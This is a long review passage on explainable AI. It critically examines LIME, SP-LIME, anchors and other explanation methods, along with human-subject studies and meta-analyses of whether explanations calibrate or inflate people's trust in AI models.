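Document 2 covers words with a total importance of 3.41, the same as Document 3 and more than Document 1, which covers 3. After Document 2, Document 3 adds nothing, Document 1 adds 1, and Document 5 adds 2. The explanations chosen, for Documents 2 and 5, cover every word except the first.

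SP-LIME tends to skip any feature that, like the first word, matters in only a few cases. If that feature caused errors for a small group of patients, a reader who looks at only a few explanations might never see it. SP-LIME is also slow, because it must explain every input before it can select which explanations to show. LIME took ten minutes per photograph on the Inception network, so 1,000 photographs would take a week. Ribeiro and colleagues also did not finish the method for images, since it needs a way to match patches between photographs.

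### Simulated users

The first LIME experiments simulated users with a computer program that followed a fixed rule for trust. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features in their book and DVD reviews as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and rejected a prediction if dropping the marked words from LIME's surrogate model changed the surrogate's answer. The researchers scored these decisions with F1, which is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A gradient-based method scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and a method that removed influential words one at a time scored below 60 in every case.

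The second simulation tested how well explanations helped a user choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user treated every artificial feature it found in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer predictions affected by those features. It chose best with SP-LIME, which did much better than randomly picked LIME explanations when the user saw only a few explanations.

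These simulations are good evidence that LIME's explanations contain the information a careful user would need. But the bad features were specified from the start in the simulations, whereas a real user has to work out which ones are bad.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The first experiment with people used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, in which the header word "Posting" predicts the class in both the training data and the standard test data. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another on posts from which they had removed many such words by hand. To test both classifiers on text from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism.

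| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone going by the standard test would pick the original classifier, which does little better than a coin toss on the web pages.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw up to six documents, with explanations of at most six words from both classifiers side by side, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each, which combined explanations from either LIME or the method that removes words one at a time with documents chosen either by SP or at random. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four versions.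 They did much better when SP picked the documents, and better with LIME than with the word-removal method.

Every version of the experiment included explanations, so it cannot show how much they helped. It shows that workers with explanations did better than someone relying on a misleading accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. That suggests workers would have struggled with the documents alone, though this compares results from different studies.

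The choice of classifiers also made the task easier. The better classifier was the one whose explanations showed more sensible words, so a worker who just preferred sensible-looking words would have chosen correctly. To test whether people can judge models by their explanations, the researchers would also have needed pairs in which the worse model had the more reasonable-looking explanations.

### Deleting the misleading words

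The second experiment tested whether non-experts could improve the original classifier. Workers saw ten documents, each with a ten-word explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five people then worked on each of the ten new classifiers, producing 50, and five more worked on each of those, producing 250.

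Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the documents. The workers had never seen those pages and did not know they existed. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for all three. In that time, workers deleted an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with randomly picked documents. They largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

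The experiment measured whether explanations could make a model more trustworthy, but nobody asked these workers whether they trusted the classifier. The gain on outside data is strong evidence that explanations could make a model more trustworthy. It is weaker evidence for LIME in particular, because no group worked from a plain list of the classifier's most common words, which might also have led people to delete "Posting" and "Host". The method also depends on people recognising a bad feature by its meaning, which is easy for an email header in a debate about religion but harder when the misleading feature is medically relevant, such as a history of asthma in a model of pneumonia risk.

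### Huskies and wolves

The third experiment measured trust directly. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

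The 27 participants were graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and in the other two the algorithm labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers, and a majority decided whether each participant had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

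| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations reduced trust by more than two thirds, which was appropriate because the model was actually detecting snow. They worked as a way of calibrating trust, at least for this model, but would have failed badly if their purpose had been to raise it.

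The change is unlikely to be due to chance. If nobody moved from distrust to trust, all seven people who changed their minds moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The study's design is a bigger problem, because every participant saw the predictions first and the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve people had already named snow on their first look, and both of the model's mistakes pointed to it, so some of the others might have thought of it on a second look. Repeating a question can also suggest to people that their first answer was wrong.

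The experiment also had no good model, so the results would have been the same if seeing explanations made participants suspicious of any model. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, described earlier, changes the model's quality and checks whether trust changes too, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues kept the model the same and added explanations. They noted that their sample was small and called for more experiments.

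### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

In all three experiments, the researchers knew the flaw in advance and could show people examples that revealed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which users do not know what to look for. They planted three kinds of spurious cue in image classifiers: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. A spurious cue is a feature that, like the snow, goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

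They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method that highlights influential pixels. Some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept named in advance. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

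| | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people who weren't warned did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any of the methods, and that people who were warned rejected it only when using TCAV. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to prevent the deployment of a bad model, since a 3 is only the middle of the scale. But the ratings also show a weaker version of the husky result, this time with a control group. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model a point lower than the control group did, while giving the normal model the same median rating as the control group. The training images did not help participants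 tell the models apart, since both models received a 3.

LIME probably shares one of the difficulties, although the study did not test it. An explanation of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag, so a user who doesn't already suspect that the model relies on it can discover this only if they happen to examine X-rays that have the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays, the four gradient methods they tested often highlighted it even for models that ignored it. The methods also struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

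*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious cues. But it scores how well an explanation method reveals those cues, and a user still has to notice them.

More recent research also supports the idea that good explanations can lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations, including LIME's, on biased models. Displays that people understood better went with less trust in those models. The study also compared surveys that differed in only one respect, such as whether the model was fair, a kind of comparison the husky experiment lacked.

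### Anchors

One can test whether users understand a model by seeing if they notice its flaws or if they can predict what it will do with a new input. LIME's inventors found that their own method has a problem with prediction. Its explanations are local, meaning they hold only for inputs similar to the one explained, but they don't show how similar an input must be. In one of their examples, LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A user could reasonably but wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good" too.

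Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule instead. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive". Such a rule is an anchor if the prediction almost always stays the same when the rest of the input changes:

E over z from D(z|A) of [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ] ≥ τ

Here *x* is the original input, *f* is the black box, *A* is the rule, and D(z|A) supplies altered inputs that still satisfy the rule. The threshold τ was 0.95, so at least 95% of the altered inputs must get the original prediction. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on more altered inputs until it identifies the most precise candidate rules. It returns the rule that applies to the most inputs among those that pass the threshold.

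The researchers compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models that estimated people's income, forecast whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answered questions about two pictures. They predicted first without explanations and then after seeing some, and could answer "I don't know". In each cell below, the first figure is the share of cases in which students made a prediction, and the second is the share of those predictions that were right.

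| | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% / 55% | 64% / 83% | 40% / 62% | 31% / 68% |
| One LIME explanation | 89% / 68% | 55% / 98% | 72% / 58% | 54% / 76% |
| One anchor | 43% / 100% | 25% / 98% | 32% / 93% | 27% / 99% |

On the first picture, LIME made students much more willing to predict but slightly less accurate when they did. They got about 41% of all cases right, up from 24%, and about 30% wrong, up from 15%. With an anchor, they got about 30% right and only 2% wrong. When students saw a second LIME explanation of the rearrest model, they made predictions in more cases, but their accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. This is close to overreliance, but the students put too much trust in their own understanding of the model rather than in its advice.

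Anchors helped mainly by showing students when they did not know enough to answer. But an anchor is useful only for the inputs it covers. For one person whose predicted income was close to the model's dividing line, the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, age and occupation. It would apply to hardly anyone else.

Two anchors can also apply to the same input and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up with the same three datasets, generated every anchor for the validation data, and found conflicting anchors in every case. Conflicts were often rarest for random forests and most common for logistic regression. A user who sees such a conflict has two rules that are both supposed to be right almost all the time, but one of them is wrong for that input.

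### Predicting every case

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the "I don't know" option. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, using models that classified film reviews and predicted income from census records. In one version of the test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half the cases in this version, so students could not succeed by assuming it would give the true answer. In the other version, students predicted how the model's output would change when the researchers edited an input.

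LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by one point, with a margin of error of almost 10. Anchors raised accuracy by five points on income and two on reviews, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the earlier study, because a method that mostly helps people know when to abstain cannot help much when they have to answer.

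LIME's gain on the income data was the only clear result among ten comparisons of five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods worked, a result at least that strong would still appear about 13% of the time. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods may have useful effects that these comparisons didn't detect.

One film review shows how LIME can mislead people about what would change a model's prediction. The model rated a sentence calling a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave the five words in its explanation weights below 0.04 each, with an intercept of 0.91, which suggests that changing a few words would make little difference. But when Hase and Bansal changed three words, the prediction became negative.

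People may also fail to use all the information an explanation contains. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to predict a model's output, a task similar to the one Hase and Bansal gave students. After 16 training examples, the program was correct 94% of the time with LIME's explanations and 82% without them. The students averaged 82% with LIME and 71% without. The program's task was easier, though, because it received the explanation for the same input whose output it had to predict.

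Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, though it had barely improved the students' predictions. Across all the methods, the researchers found no evidence that students predicted the model's output better after explanations they had rated more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

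## Do people trust an AI more when a virtual agent presents its explanations?

The ratings in Hase and Bansal's study suggest that people judge an explanation partly on things other than what it teaches them. One of these may be who or what presents it. Katharina Weitz, a researcher at the University of Augsburg, and her colleagues tested this by having a virtual agent, an on-screen character named Gloria, talk people through LIME's output. They took up a suggestion by the researchers De Graaf and Malle that people apply human traits to autonomous systems and so expect them to explain themselves as humans do.

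### Ten words and a character named Gloria

In *Do you trust me?* (2019), Weitz, Schiller and colleagues asked 30 people to speak ten English words into a microphone. A neural network guessed each word from its spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The network had learned only eight of the words, so it was certain to get the other two, "core" and "eleven", wrong. The researchers included these two so that people would also see explanations of mistakes.

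After each word, the screen showed the network's prediction, its confidence score, and the spectrogram with LIME's colours on top. Green patches counted towards the prediction and red patches against it. Few people can read a spectrogram, so the display also marked where each phoneme, or unit of sound, began and ended.

Fifteen people worked with this display alone. The other 15 also had Gloria, who commented on it aloud, with facial expressions and gestures. She might say that the system was "pretty sure" it had heard "seven", or that the second phoneme strongly supported the guess. The researchers designed her comments to repeat what was already on the screen, so that her group got no extra information.

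Everyone then filled in the 12-statement Trust in Automation questionnaire, and the group with Gloria trusted the system more. The paper gives average scores of 5.12 with Gloria and 4.48 without her, on a scale from 1 to 7, but 5.12 looks like a misprint for 5.42. The paper also lists the average rating for each statement, and these average 5.42 when the distrust statements are reversed. The reported test statistic (t = 3.29) and effect size (g = 1.17) fit 5.42 too, whereas 5.12 would give about 2.25 and 0.80. Gloria's effect was therefore 0.94 points, which is more than a standard deviation and larger than the printed averages suggest.

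Gloria mainly made people less suspicious. Average agreement with the five distrust statements was 1.3 points lower with her, while agreement with the seven trust statements was only 0.7 points higher. The largest difference was in wariness of the system, which was 3.80 without her and 1.53 with her. People who saw her also found the system less deceptive and agreed more that they could trust it. The differences on the other nine statements were not statistically significant, and the group with Gloria rated the system's integrity slightly lower.

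All 30 people saw LIME's explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of the presenter and cannot show whether explanations raise trust. The network was the same for both groups and was bound to fail on the same two words, so the extra trust had nothing to do with its reliability. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this extra trust was unwarranted. Trusting the network also demanded little of the participants, since they lost nothing when it misrecognized "eleven".

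### Text, voice and body

The journal article *Let me explain!* (Weitz, Schiller and colleagues, 2020; in print 2021) examined which parts of the virtual agent Gloria mattered. Sixty people, in four groups of 15, spoke the same ten words. One group read Gloria's comments, another heard them in a synthetic voice, and a third heard them while watching a 3D character who moved her lips and gestured. The fourth group had no agent.

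| Group | What Gloria added | Average trust (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Nothing | 4.48 | 0.86 |
| Text | Written comments | 4.89 | 0.95 |
| Voice | Spoken comments | 5.12 | 0.79 |
| Embodied | Spoken comments and a moving body | 5.42 | 0.69 |

The researchers predicted that trust would rise steadily from the first group to the last, and a test for a linear trend supported this prediction. They concluded that text raised trust, voice raised it further, and a visible body raised it further still.

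The test checks for an overall trend and does not establish the separate steps between neighbouring groups. It gives the four averages weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and checks whether the weighted sum is reliably above zero. Here the sum is 3 × (5.42 − 4.48) + (5.12 − 4.89), or 2.82 + 0.23 = 3.05. The two outer groups account for 92% of it, so the trend would have been significant even if text and voice had produced the same trust. With 15 people per group and this much variation between people, two groups need to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant, but neighbouring groups differ by only 0.41, 0.23 and 0.30.

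The groups with no agent and with an embodied agent also appear to be the same people as in 2019. The journal article's embodied group has ten men and five women, with an average age of 28.2 and a standard deviation of 8.6, as did the 2019 group with Gloria. The group without an agent matches its 2019 counterpart just as closely, and the average trust scores and their standard deviations are identical once the misprint is corrected. Two separate samples would be very unlikely to agree on so many figures. The journal article is therefore not an independent replication, although it cites the 2019 paper as having found "similar results". Its new evidence comes from the 30 people in the text and voice groups, whose scores fall between those of the other two groups.

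That is still a plausible pattern, and trust differed greatly between the embodied group and the group without an agent, but the cause is less clear. Gloria's comments added no facts, but they turned a green patch on an unfamiliar picture into a sentence about a particular sound. Participants said that her remarks about phonemes helped them, and those who could see her said that her pointing drew their attention to the right part of the spectrogram. Some of the extra trust may have come from being able to follow the display more easily, and some from the presence of a human-like character. The researchers could have separated these effects by adding a group that read the same comments without a named agent, or one in which Gloria chatted without explaining anything.

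### A halo around the explanation

At the end of the study, participants rated whether LIME's pictures were sufficient as explanations. The average was around 4 out of 7, and no group averaged above 5. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.495), so they give no clear evidence that Gloria made the pictures more useful.

Weitz and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a halo effect might explain the slightly higher ratings in the voice and embodied groups. A halo effect occurs when a good impression of something in one respect improves people's opinion of it in others. People who trusted the network more might have judged its explanations more generously. But differences this small could easily be due to chance.

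A halo effect is a more plausible explanation for the trust scores themselves. People who enjoyed Gloria's voice and gestures may also have viewed the network she was commenting on more favorably. This doesn't fit the results perfectly, because the voice group gave Gloria herself the highest average ratings for trustworthiness and likeability, while the embodied group trusted the network most. But the groups are too small for either ordering to be strong evidence.

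Weitz and colleagues were aware that such effects could be misused. They wrote that knowing how design choices influence trust might make people more alert to such methods.

### Does human-likeness cause trust?

Weitz and colleagues report that in an older experiment, *An empirical study on the trustworthiness of life-like interface agents*, van Mulken, André and Müller (1999) found no significant increase in trust when they added a personified agent to an interface, and thought the poor quality of agents at the time might be the reason. Elisabeth André also worked on the experiments with Gloria, and she and her later colleagues suggested that Gloria succeeded because she was more lifelike. That may be right, but the experiments were twenty years apart, and none of them compared a crude agent with a lifelike one.

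Trust scores also don't always match behaviour. In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people worked towards a shared goal with a partner presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They reported more trust in the more human-like partners but were no more likely to take their advice. Only the quality of the advice affected whether people took it. Weitz's participants had no advice to accept or reject, so we don't know whether Gloria would have changed their decisions.

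Chatbots have made the same question matter to many more people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, the researchers asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and more than a fifth mentioned the speed of the chatbot's replies, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

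In the second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied a chatbot's presentation and social behaviour. The more human-like presentation had a human name and icon, an informal tone and uneven response times. The more human-like social behaviour included showing warmth and asking follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, people rated the version designed to be most human-like 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version designed to be least human-like, but no higher for intelligence or competence.

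The researchers measured trust with survey questions and with a trust game, in which people risk real money on whether a partner will return it. Some design choices that increased trust in one country lowered it in another. These country results are exploratory, and the chatbot was making conversation, not explaining a prediction. Still, they make it hard to assume that everyone reacts to a friendly agent as 30 or 60 people at one German university did.

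### Explanation as conversation

Weitz's participants also wanted fuller explanations in words, comparisons with other words the network might have heard, and a chance to ask questions. The researchers linked these wishes to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things to each other, which drew four lessons for XAI from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

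Explanations are contrastive. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) write in *Explainable AI* that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected, though the person sometimes leaves Q unspoken. They add, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

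LIME could not provide the contrastive explanation that Weitz's participants most needed. Someone who said "eleven" and saw a different word on the screen would want to know why the network had not recognised "eleven". For wrong predictions, the display showed LIME's pictures for the network's three most likely words. But "eleven" was not among the words the network could output, so it had no probability for LIME to explain. One participant complained that it was unclear what a perfectly spoken word would look like. Weitz and colleagues suggested showing people examples of correctly recognised words for comparison.

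Miller's other lessons are that people select one or two causes instead of listing them all, that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explanations are social, since the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to know. Gloria followed these lessons only in part. She was selective in picking out a single phoneme, but she also reported the network's confidence, which is a probability. She spoke from a fixed set of phrases, so she could not answer questions or notice when a listener was confused.

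Miller's account of what people look for in an explanation gives designers good reason to expect that people will prefer a contrastive, conversational explanation to a coloured spectrogram. It gives less reason to expect that they will judge the AI more accurately, since an explainer who picks one cause to suit the listener can also pick a misleading one.

### Counterfactual X-rays

In *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), Weitz and several of the same colleagues later tested a contrastive explanation directly, using a classifier that labelled chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. To explain why an X-ray was labelled pneumonia rather than healthy, their system altered the image just enough to change the classifier's label. Such an altered input is called a counterfactual explanation.

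To make these pictures, the researchers trained two image generators together. One turned X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of diseased ones, and the other did the reverse. Training penalised the pair if an image sent through both came back looking different from the original, which discouraged needless changes. The resulting pictures of the other condition would look realistic but might not change the classifier's answer, so the researchers added a penalty for failing to change it. With this penalty, the share of altered images that changed the answer rose from 38% to 95%.

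The researchers then recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers to give each pixel a score. A slider faded the original X-ray into the explanation. For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the AI's. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on six.

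People who saw counterfactuals predicted the AI's decisions much better than those who saw LIME, by about one and a half standard deviations. They also described its reasoning better. The classifier had learned to detect cloudiness in the lungs, which is a matter of degree. LIME can highlight the part of the lung the classifier relied on, but that part is much the same whether the lung is cloudy or clear. Participants with LIME or LRP often concluded that the AI was paying attention to particular organs or regions, such as the abdomen or the spine. The counterfactuals showed the cloudiness appear or disappear. Counterfactuals might have less of an advantage for a classifier that relies on the presence or position of objects.

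The results for trust are less clear. People who saw counterfactuals trusted the AI significantly more than those who saw LRP, but not significantly more than those who saw LIME, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage over both. Mertes and colleagues noted that the LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group while understanding it much less, and suggested that this trust might not be justified. It is uncertain how similar the two groups' trust was, because the reported figures conflict. The paper gives t = −0.29 with p = 0.07, but a t that small corresponds to a p of about 0.77. The groups hardly differed if the t is right, but if the p is right, the counterfactual group may well have trusted the AI more, with the difference narrowly missing significance.

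Higher trust would not have been a clear success anyway, because the AI was wrong on half the X-rays that participants saw. After each X-ray, they learned the AI's diagnosis but not the correct one, so they could not tell how accurate the AI was. Someone could understand that the AI looks for cloudiness and still not know whether to trust its diagnoses.

### Explanations in a language model's words

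Gloria spoke from prepared phrases, but a language model can now write a new explanation of a picture like LIME's. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether such text helps, using seven explanation graphics from published research, including a LIME chart of heart-attack risk, two SHAP plots and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. For each graphic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote text explaining what the AI was for, how to read the graphic, what it showed in this case and how it could help.

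In August 2026, 128 people rated all seven graphics twice, once with the text and once without it. Half saw the versions with text first. On five-point scales, the text raised their average agreement that they understood how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their average trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used XAI tools gained more. Trust rose for 56% of participants, stayed the same for 23% and fell for 20%.

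Almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding, as one would expect if the text built trust by making the graphics clearer. But the researchers never checked whether people had understood the graphics correctly. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could also create an illusion of understanding, and their data fit either explanation.

The trust result depends on people having rated both versions. In the first round of ratings, half the participants had seen only graphics with text and the other half only graphics without it. In that round alone, the text still raised perceived understanding by 0.35, but it raised trust by just 0.10 (margin of error −0.13 to +0.32). Truss and colleagues note that this comparison is much less precise and does not rule out the full effect. Still, people who see the same graphic again with a helpful text added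 can easily guess which rating is supposed to go up.

Some of the texts also gave reasons for trust unrelated to explaining the graphic. Three of the seven texts cited performance figures, two of them favourable. The text about the circuit board reported that heat maps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%, which might well raise a reader's trust whether or not they understood the heat map. When the researchers left out the two favourable cases, the trust gain shrank to 0.21, and when they left out all three, it was 0.22, so the figures explain little of the effect. The texts still lean favourable more generally, because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to end each one with how the explanation helps real users. A fairer test would also include a faulty model and a text that points out the fault, to see whether trust goes down.

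The time people spent on each page raises another doubt. The circuit-board text is almost 200 words long, which usually takes most of a minute to read. The median time on that page, including the time to enter ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. At least half the participants can't have read all of it, yet this graphic produced the largest gains in both perceived understanding and trust. In an earlier round with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, the median time on that page was 31.6 seconds with the text, about twice as long as without it. Trust rose by 0.30 points across all seven graphics in that round, about as much as among the later participants, who hardly slowed down to read.

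## Across many studies, do explanations raise trust and improve decisions?

Single experiments disagree about whether explanations raise trust. Explanations lowered trust in the husky classifier, for example, while GPT-5.6 Sol's text raised trust in the predictions it described. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Separate meta-analyses of trust and decisions have found that explanations have a weak positive relationship with trust and almost no benefit for decisions.

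### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computing papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 of the 1,305 they found. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust.

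The results varied a lot between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance. They estimated the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, most of them lie between about 0 and 0.4. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average correlation, and a new study could easily find no relationship or one twice as strong as the average.

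Journals may also prefer studies that find an effect, which would inflate the average. Atf and Lewis checked for this with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision. The chart would be lopsided if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but they judged it symmetrical. They reported no statistical test of its symmetry, and judging a funnel plot by eye is unreliable when studies differ this much.

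The paper also reports its results inconsistently, giving the correlation as 0.194 in places and listing two very different test statistics, 17.1 and 7.68. The smaller statistic would make the confidence interval about twice as wide, though still well above zero. Atf and Lewis also list 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, but do not explain how they got correlations from those studies.

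A more serious limitation is that a correlation does not show that explanations cause trust. In a survey, someone who likes a news app may say both that it explains itself well and that they trust it, even if the explanations had no effect on them. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees an explanation, so people who already like the system are equally likely to be in either group. Atf and Lewis gave no separate figure for randomised experiments. If all 90 results had come from experiments with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 would mean explanations raised trust by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the true causal effect could be quite different.

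### Eggs and intervals

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) found in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* that every kind of explanation they tested was associated with higher trust. In their experiment, 213 people tried to make perfect soft-boiled eggs with a simulated machine. For each egg, they adjusted up to five settings, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude. An AI suggested values that were slightly wrong, and participants had five attempts at each egg.

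For the first three eggs, participants saw only the suggested values. For the next three, they also saw an explanation, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each set.

| Format | Trust without explanations | Trust with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Text | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| All participants | 58.6 | 61.2 |

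The overall rise of 2.6 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly. Participants also got better at the task, producing perfect eggs 54% of the time with explanations and 29% without.

Everyone did the task without explanations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Trust may then have risen because people were succeeding more often, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. The explanations also contained better advice than the suggestions they accompanied. For an ostrich egg, the AI suggested a yolk temperature of 63 degrees, but the recommended range in its explanation was 61 to 62, and the correct value was 62. That range gave people good reason to trust the system more, but they might have trusted it just as much if it had given the range without an explanation.

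A randomised experiment with a group that gets no explanation avoids the problem of practice. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared such a group with three others, which saw feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value that would change the AI's output, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. Only the interval version significantly improved both people's understanding and their demonstrated trust, which makes it hard to conclude from the egg experiment that format does not matter in general.

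### Explanations with nothing in them

People may respond to being given a reason and pay little attention to what the reason is. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found this in an experiment at a library copying machine. When a researcher asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

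In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, which the app recommended for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third got real explanations of how the app used those details and how certain it was.

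| | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues did not test these results statistically because the groups were so small. Even so, the difference in trust between the first two groups, 2 out of 10 against 9 out of 10, would arise by chance only about once in 180 experiments, although the study asked several questions, which makes a chance difference on one of them more likely. The salad result is weaker and may have another cause. The placebo explanation for the meals included a promise that the recommended one would give the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have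 been responding to that promise.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert randomly assigned 37 teenagers to real, placebo or no explanations on a website that recommended maths exercises. Placebo explanations made no significant difference. Real ones, which estimated how many attempts an exercise would take, raised a combined trust score. That score included how transparent the site seemed, which an explanation could raise without increasing trust in it. Ratings of the site's competence also rose, but the researchers found no significant increase when they asked directly about trust in the recommendations.

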